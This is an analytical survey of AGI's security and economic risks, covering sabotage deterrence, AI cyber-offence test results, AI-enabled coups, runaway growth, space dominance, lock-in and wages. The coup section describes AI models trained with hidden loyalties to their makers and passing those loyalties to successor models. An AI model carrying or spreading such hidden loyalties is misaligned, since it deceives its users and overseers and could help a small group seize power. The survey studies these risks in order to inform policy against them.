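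Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, set out a wider list in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power between countries, or let non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act with agency of their own, and the race to build AGI might make the world unstable. They point out that the race could be destabilising even if AGI never arrived, because governments act on what they think their rivals are about to achieve. They warn that a policy that helps with one problem can make another worse. For example, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon first makes its rivals more nervous.

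### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to keep such a race from ending in war. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI to sabotage the project. It might first hack the computers that train the model and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. Because every government would know this, they argue, none would try to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond.

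Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and worried that such a policy could itself lead to escalation. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, based on secret reports about a computer program. If those reports are wrong, the sabotage could start a needless conflict.

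David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic to deterrence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argued that states would need clearer limits that they could enforce earlier. One trigger in the original proposal is AI that improves itself with little human help, but companies are likely to approach this gradually, so a foreign government may never be able to tell when a company has crossed the line. Sabotage would also only delay a project spread over many sites.

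The proposal still has some value, because states may sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. If they do, agreed limits and remote data centres would make a disaster less likely. But this is a much weaker claim than the claim that the threat of sabotage will stop the race.

### What happened in cyber security in 2026

Most of this argument concerns weapons that nobody has built. The evidence is better for computer hacking, because testers can measure how well AI hacks and security agencies can see how attackers use AI.

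In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it.

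On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target system in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the models a goal and no further help. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

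Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

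Criminals don't need the best models to use AI in cyberattacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security firms had written to test their clients' defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC thinks that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen.

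That fits the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a genuine account. The damage can still be serious. Some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an attack that the prime minister described as "AI-enabled".

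In 2026 AI mostly made old kinds of attack easier, which is consistent with Nielsen's argument. The December tests suggest that this may not last. Models that can do original security research could find weaknesses that nobody has listed, and current good practice would give less protection against those.

### Who adopts the defence first

The same technology can also help defenders, and in cyber security they may eventually benefit more than attackers. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10% of them independently. The attackers then know of about nine flaws that the defenders have missed. If better AI lets both sides find 50%, that number rises to 25. But at 90% it falls to nine, and at 99% to about one, because the defenders have repaired nearly everything. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) describes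 this pattern, in which growing investment first favours attackers and later defenders.

The calculation assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repaired only half, at 99% the attackers would still have about 50 flaws to use, and each improvement in AI would have helped them. Haigh advised British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can't update. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new and that the tools to follow it already existed. But a power company may depend on equipment it can't easily update or do without.

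Attackers can adopt a new AI model more quickly than defenders. A criminal group needs nobody's approval and can try the model on thousands of targets the same day, while a hospital has to test an update first in case it breaks something patients depend on. In 2025 the NCSC forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Some governments have begun to use such models for defence. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a month in which teams used them to look for flaws in the code of nine government organisations. The head start lasts only until attackers have an equally capable model. In 2025 open models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. The AI Security Institute found that the gap had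 since narrowed, but warned that open models might not catch up with the latest advances as quickly. If they do catch up as quickly, a hospital that takes a year to replace its old systems will finish after the head start has ended.

Defence against pathogens takes longer, because nobody can protect eight billion people overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet lamps and setting up a system to spot new diseases early. These measures would work against many pathogens, including ones nobody has thought of, but somebody has to pay for them and factories have to make the equipment before an emergency. Nielsen points out that companies earn money by making their own AI behave well but have little reason to supply this kind of safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly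 higher for many years, even though technology can also provide protection.

A state that is about to finish a missile shield before its rival may provoke an attack, a danger that doesn't arise when one hospital repairs its software before others. One answer is to share the shield, as Ronald Reagan offered to do when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the Americans wouldn't even share their dairy equipment.

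## Concentration of power and its permanence

Weapons that work without soldiers would change politics within countries as well as between them. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at night and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds blocked their way, many of the soldiers and police were slow to act, and within three hours 190 members had entered the building and voted to cancel the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police had followed orders half-heartedly.

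Every ruler also needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and these supporters can desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this point from *The Logic of Political Survival*, by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, but the regime still fell in 1989, partly because its security forces didn't fire on the crowds.

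### What loyal AI changes

If AI and robots did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, a ruler would need the loyalty of only the few people who controlled those systems. Suppose a coup needs ten officers who decide independently, each of whom is 90% likely to obey. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If ten copies of one AI system replace them, and the system is 90% likely to obey, the chance that all ten obey is 90%, because the copies behave alike.

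A plotter can also test in advance whether an AI would cooperate. Asking a general whether he would arrest the parliament is dangerous, since he may report the conversation. A plotter with private access to a model could ask it the same question a thousand times, and retrain it if it refused.

Automation could also make coups harder. If one copy of an AI would refuse an unlawful order, every copy would, and nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who decides which orders the AI obeys, and on whether anyone else can check.

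### Routes to a coup

The most detailed account of how people might exploit this is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They think that a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects. They describe three ways AI would make a coup easier.

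One way to concentrate power is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs the institution. A president could do this gradually and for respectable reasons, since automated departments would be cheaper and faster. Each replacement might be lawful, but together they would leave few officials who could resign in protest or leak a document.

Another way power could become concentrated is through AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model that serves its customers well but is secretly designed to help its makers take power later. Very few people would have to know about it. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models, including ones that the armed forces buy.

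The remaining route to concentrated power is exclusive access to the most advanced AI. A company whose AI was improving quickly might keep its best systems for itself. A few executives would then control the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while the government responsible for regulating them would have only the previous year's model.

Plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an automated army is an unusually attractive target for hackers, because a successful cyberattack could give them control of it, rather than just disabling it as it would ordinary forces. During an industrial explosion, a leading company might build its own robot army.

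Nobody has attempted a coup like this, so the case rests on reasoning about abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Each route also has an obstacle. Armies take years to adopt new equipment, and generals and legislators would notice if robots were replacing most of the soldiers. A secret loyalty would have to go undetected in every audit and by every rival's model that examined the code. Exclusive access gives much less of an advantage if competitors are only three months behind. But some of these obstacles depend on policy. For example, an auditor can't find a hidden loyalty if no law gives them access to the model.

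### How a lead can grow

A country might also come to dominate others without a coup or a war, by growing faster than they do. With ordinary exponential growth, a head start doesn't make a country grow faster than others. If one country's output is eight times another's and both grow by 3% a year, its output will still be eight times as large in a century.

A head start matters much more if growth keeps speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's output at time t is e^(t²). Two countries follow this same path, but one of them is a unit of time ahead. The ratio of their outputs is

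e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

| Time t | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 8,103 | 55 | 148 |

The follower's output always lags the leader's by exactly one unit of time, but the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises because the leader's output grows by a larger factor in each successive unit.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If both countries run out of new technology and resources when output reaches 8,103, the leader stops growing at t = 2, the follower catches up at t = 3, and the 148-fold gap disappears. If the follower could instead cut its delay to a tenth of a unit by copying the leader's inventions, the leader's output at t = 2 would be only 1.8 times the follower's.

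Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the idea in more detail. It uses an equation in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, because a bigger economy can build more AI and robots to do its work. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the smaller bloc has grown to 2.5 times its original size, the larger has grown tenfold and has 86% of the total. (Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.)

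Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. To do that, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, and notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar gain would put the United States at about 70%, if it means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

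Cutting off trade would be expensive at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print them. But a government might accept a temporary loss if output were doubling every year, because it could soon recover what it lost.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and any country that buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to help foreigners, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The companies could earn a great deal by, for instance, directing German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany.

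A LessWrong forum commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying. They argue that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. This is a fair point about research methods, but it doesn't apply to machines a company has already sold abroad.

To dominate the world, the leading country would probably have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, at the expense of its own companies. Forethought thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country could also stop the spread, since it could overrule the companies, so a coup there would make world domination more likely.

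Members of a winning bloc could later be outgrown themselves. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone starting the process. But the worry wouldn't stop a single country, whose government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

A company would find it harder to outgrow the world. The world's productive equipment and buildings are worth about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of machines and a nine-month lead in AI would need its machines to double every month to overtake this, reaching $512 trillion. If they doubled in a year, the essay's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion by the end of its lead. The author later added that a company might outgrow the world after a software intelligence explosion,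 when AI could design much faster machines.

### Space as a test case

If growth on Earth reaches a ceiling, those behind the leader eventually catch up, but they might never do so if the leader has already taken most of the resources beyond Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have a far higher ceiling than everyone else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could in this way turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without military action.

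MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the expansion of Russia, which used better weapons to take an enormous territory between the 16th century and 1900 and has kept most of it through several changes of regime. There may be nobody to fight in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory there, but lawyers disagree about who owns what a company mines.

The leader may not be able to take more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw what was at stake and sent their own machines. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* are sceptical that space favours one permanent winner. One says that power and data are hard to send over planetary distances and that radiation causes constant damage. Another suspects that Earth has enough room for growth that a leader could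 become dominant before going to space.

The United States already has a large lead in space launch. In the podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (Forethought, November 2026), Avi Parrack, who studied space governance at Forethought, and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying. They also considered whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of orbit. The space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence system, would make this more feasible, because a satellite that can hit a climbing missile could probably also hit a rocket carrying a rival's satellites.

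Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, dazzling them with lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude others but not to use it. That ability could still influence a bargain between the United States and China, since each would know what the other might do if talks failed.

Four days after the podcast came out, Starship reached orbit, released a batch of satellites and returned to its launch tower, which caught it. It was the first time a fully reusable upper stage had come back. A rival American rocket, Vulcan, failed the next day. But Dreier (2026) emphasises in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* that this lead belongs to a company. SpaceX plans to retire its older rockets and seems to want Starship mainly for its own satellites and for AI data centres in orbit. It doesn't have to launch anything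 for outside customers, including the government.

Data centres in orbit would get almost constant sunlight, but according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, they depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. If it does, one company could control both the cheapest way into space and a large part of the world's AI hardware.

Even that wouldn't give SpaceX control of the weapons. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX from the contest to develop interceptor satellites for the Golden Dome missile defense system after it fell short in the first stage, although the company still works on other parts of the system. The US Congressional Budget Office expects the interceptor network to cost more than $700 billion.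 Using the launch lead to shut others out would therefore take years of expensive work that rivals could watch.

Beyond the solar system, the argument that power could become permanent depends more on physics than on politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, enough to send one to each reachable galaxy, would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Because nothing travels faster than light, a rival that started later could hardly overtake them. If settled star systems are also easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, the first division of the stars might be permanent. This possibility is a reason to agree on rules early, but it is not a prediction, because nobody knows how to build a probe that could slow down, land and start an industry.

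### Lock-in

A permanent advantage in resources is one example of lock-in, a state in which particular rulers, rules or values become very hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock in* lists several definitions, including a broad one that counts any feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a narrower definition based on Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If that agency is an AGI and its values never change, Riedel considers those values locked in.

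Regimes usually end because rulers die, supporters change their minds, subjects rebel or foreigners defeat them. AI could weaken each of these causes.

Even a ruler who avoids a coup must eventually leave the state to successors who want different things, but AI servants could keep the same values. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace its AI workforce with fresh copies, which would remove any drift in values. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged. People gradually reinterpret old texts, but a regime could also preserve the way its rules are interpreted by copying the AI that interprets them.

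Surveillance could stop rebellions before they began. East Germany had to recruit thousands of informants to listen to conversations, whereas AI could listen to every conversation and pick out the dissenters. Reliable lie detectors would let a government test its officials' loyalty every week. The same tools could find someone making a virus or a general planning a coup, so even a democracy might want them.

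Binding commitments could stop people from reversing their own decisions. Two countries might program their automated armies to enforce a treaty, in a way that each could verify. This could end an arms race, but the treaty would still bind both countries if they came to regret it. The US Constitution already contains a mild version of such a commitment, a rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The largest state now has more than 60 times as many people as the smallest, up from about 13 times in 1790. Americans who wanted badly enough to change the rule could still write a new constitution, unless automated soldiers enforced the old one.

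A world government would have no foreign enemies. It might form because one country outgrew or defeated the others, or because the great powers agreed to it to stop a dangerous race. In the second case, its founders might mean well and write the constitution carefully, but they would be in a hurry, and no rival state would exist to show that another system worked better.

### Could any regime last that long?

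In the 2021 Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky described lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a complicated set of values in full detail and to build an institution that pursued them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The institution could do this if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

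The argument relies on computers being able to correct errors in digital information. Suppose an institution keeps 25 copies of its founding model, and each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year. Once a year the institution compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. The original is lost only if at least 13 copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 5 in 10^20, so the institution could expect to go a trillion years without losing it.

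This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but all 25 would share any flaw in the original design and any back door that a hacker found. Even perfectly preserved values can be hard to apply. A model loyal to a dead ruler has to work out what he would have wanted done about technologies he never heard of, and two copies facing different problems could reach different conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult the original minds about new cases, but this would work only if those minds judged consistently.

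A regime can last that long only if its yearly risk of falling is very low. With a 1% risk each year, it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the yearly risk below one in a million. It must do so despite unforeseen inventions, unless it bans research, and a ban is safe only if no competitor remains outside the regime's control. The oldest human institutions, such as the Catholic Church, have lasted about 2,000 years, and their teachings and power have changed a great deal.

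These are good reasons to doubt that a regime would last a trillion years, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would last two centuries. A regime with a 0.3% chance of falling each year would be more likely than not to survive that long. A world dictatorship that lasted 200 years would rule several generations, and it could divide up the solar system before it fell.

### Liberal democracy after AGI

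*Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), gives an optimistic answer to the question in the title of a piece published by Forethought, *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026). Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government are still the best way to approach the far future, and that writers who worry about lock-in and gradual disempowerment underestimate how often liberal institutions have steered societies past predicted crises.

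Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* examines whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI, space settlement and explosive growth. According to an interview about the paper, most of them do, and several get stronger. The paper also favors improving existing institutions step by step over designing an ideal society in advance. This approach suits an unpredictable future, since institutions that can be revised don't have to get everything right at the start.

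*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that superintelligence, even if aligned, would end the balance of power that democracy depends on, in which no individual can do too much damage. For example, if a US defence agency built the first superintelligence, the head of the training programme could decide to seize power, and nobody could stop them. On this view, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first.

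The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Goldstein and Salib mainly defend democracy as the best system to have, while the essay predicts that people will lose it. They disagree mainly about how reassuring history is. Liberal societies survived past crises when governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and willing workers. That need may be why they survived, and AI could remove it.

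But the pessimistic essay's conclusion depends on one AI project being so far ahead that nobody can resist it. If several companies and countries have systems of similar ability, as Forethought's argument about the spread of technology suggests, a single director couldn't take over so easily. The essay's conclusion is too strong as a default expectation, but it describes what could happen if one project got far ahead and its leaders answered to nobody.

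### The danger of sharing power too widely

One way to prevent a human takeover is to give many people access to powerful AI. But wide access also gives more people the ability to make weapons, which makes it more likely that one of them will do so.

*AGI Governments and Free Societies* draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Officials with automated surveillance could build a "despotic Leviathan", or companies and private groups with their own AGI could become so capable that the state lost its authority, leaving an "absent Leviathan". Either danger could also lead to the other. For instance, a government could respond to an attack by a private group with emergency powers that it never gave up.

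Attempts to control the technology can also concentrate power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or equivalent hardware, outside monitored buildings. A council led by the United States and China would run it. This would make it much harder for a terrorist group or an ambitious executive to build a superintelligence in secret, but it would give two governments a great deal of authority over everyone else's computing. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race opens more.

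One compromise is to share some abilities and restrict others. Courts, opposition parties and journalists could have AI as good as the government's at reading budgets and legal documents, while only a few closely watched laboratories could use models that design viruses. Separating safe abilities from dangerous ones is easiest in biology, because few people need help with viruses to hold a government to account. It is much harder in computer security. An opposition party that wants to check the army's robots for secret loyalties needs a model very good at finding hidden flaws in software, and the same model could help the party take over the robots. Rival groups could also agree in advance to share power, so that none of them would have to defeat the others.

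## Work, income and human bargaining power

Most people neither command soldiers nor own factories, and their influence over those who do comes largely from their work. When train drivers strike, their employer has to negotiate, and a government that impoverishes its workers loses tax revenue. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, people could lose this influence even if nobody seized power by force. Whether they would also become poor depends on wages and on who owns the machines.

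### Wages when machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats every job as a bundle of small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a column of figures. As computing improves, machines can take on tasks that need more computation.

Automation pushes wages both up and down. If robots lay bricks, builders can finish more houses and need more electricians, whose pay rises. But the bricklayers may retrain as electricians, which brings the pay down again. Investment helps workers because each new machine makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital (machines, buildings and equipment) grows compared with automation. If automation gets too far ahead, there aren't enough human-only tasks to employ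 everyone. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
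| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages collapse even without full automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, concludes that economic policy must be able to adapt as the path becomes clearer.

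These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The deadlines of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Korinek and Suh answer the objection that new technology has always created new jobs by arguing that a new job recombines old mental operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what you want, drafting, reading and judging the result. A machine that could do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

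### Level wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why wages needn't fall to zero even when AI can do everything. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. If the computers needed to replace an accountant could earn $50,000 a year elsewhere, an employer would rather hire a person for any salary below $50,000, but would not pay more than that.

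Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do it, alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only if it pays less than it would cost to automate.

In the simplest case, output is proportional to the total of machine and human work. For example, an economy might have 100 workers who each do as much as one unit of computing power, with each unit producing $50,000 a year.

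| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $7.5 million | $50,000 | 67% |
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

No worker has taken a pay cut, but the owners of the computers now receive 99% of all income. If the value of human work doubled over the same period, the wage would rise to $100,000, but labour's share would be only 2%.

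Labour's share may take a while to fall this far. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains still do far more computing than the world's computers. Computing capacity would have to grow between 8 million and 800 million times for labour's share to fall to 1%, which would take about 17 to 22 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. But AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work, which would make the fall come sooner.

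Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their pay outside it must be at least as high. Wages do collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, but their starting economy already has plenty of machines that make workers more productive, whereas Restrepo's has workers and no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is 0.5, which is also what people would earn with no machines at all. So the guarantee covers only what people could produce with their bare hands, which is much less than they earn now. A zone without AI would still need lorries and tools, and would have to buy them at prices set by an economy in which machines earn far higher returns.

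Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee also fails if people need land or another resource in fixed supply. Total income from wages and rents would still not fall, but tenants could be worse off because they pay rent and don't receive any.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, so workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack an algorithm for a task, they can automate it as soon as someone finds one. In that case, the last people able to do a bottleneck task might earn very high wages for a year and then suddenly lose most of that income.

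### The American figures in late 2026

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year 2026 is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. On a narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 53.0%, the lowest since 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

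Labour's share of income began falling long before modern AI, from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Economists attribute the fall to cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very profitable firms with few employees. Alphabet, for example, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. The statistics also understate labour's share, because many law and hedge fund partners now receive their pay in a form that is counted as profit.

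Labour's share has fallen faster in recent years, and AI may be part of the reason. Pre-tax corporate profits rose by 23.4% in a year to a record 13.2% of domestic income, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. However, much of the technology companies' profit comes from building AI rather than from replacing workers with it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the newspaper that AI could already be lowering labour's share by taking over tasks that highly paid people used to do. For example, a computer science graduate might still find a job, but one that pays less.

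Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* (2026), while hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation. This is a mild version of the outcome Restrepo describes, in which pay rises but labour's share of income falls. If the gap stayed the same, labour's share would halve in about 64 years. Workers did worse on another measure, average hourly earnings, which economists expected to have risen by 3% in the year to November, less than prices.

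US nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter, The Tribune reports. That is fast for the country, but it covers a single quarter and is far below the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Layoffs hardly changed in September, and job openings rose. These figures show that workers are getting a smaller share of a growing economy, but not that AI is the main cause or that mass replacement has begun.

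### Who owns the machines

If wages become a small part of income, inequality will depend mostly on who owns capital. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers to use it. An extra hammer is of little use without someone to swing it, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can do the workers' part, accumulating capital will no longer have this equalizing effect.

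The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, because poorer families' wealth is often in their homes, which don't help make robots. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

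The gap could keep widening after that. If two families with equal fortunes both earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 60%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 12% a year. After 50 years the first family is about 14 times richer than the second, although the second has also become enormously rich. Large investors can also buy into private firms that are closed to ordinary savers, and such firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour.

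Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they wrongly infer from capital's rising share of income that it will reach 100%. The share could level off at 60% or 70%, because investors stop adding machines once the returns no longer cover their costs. Rapid progress raises those costs by making machines lose value faster. An investor who wants a 5% annual return on a machine that loses a tenth of its value each year needs it to earn 15%, but if next year's model halves its value, it has to earn 55%.

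This is a good reason to expect labour to keep mattering for a long time, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent halt. Machines lose value that quickly only because the same money soon buys better ones, so the economy's capacity can keep growing even as investors write off the old ones. Scarce land, which Albrecht also mentions as a possible limit, might keep labour's share above zero, but it wouldn't protect wages. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

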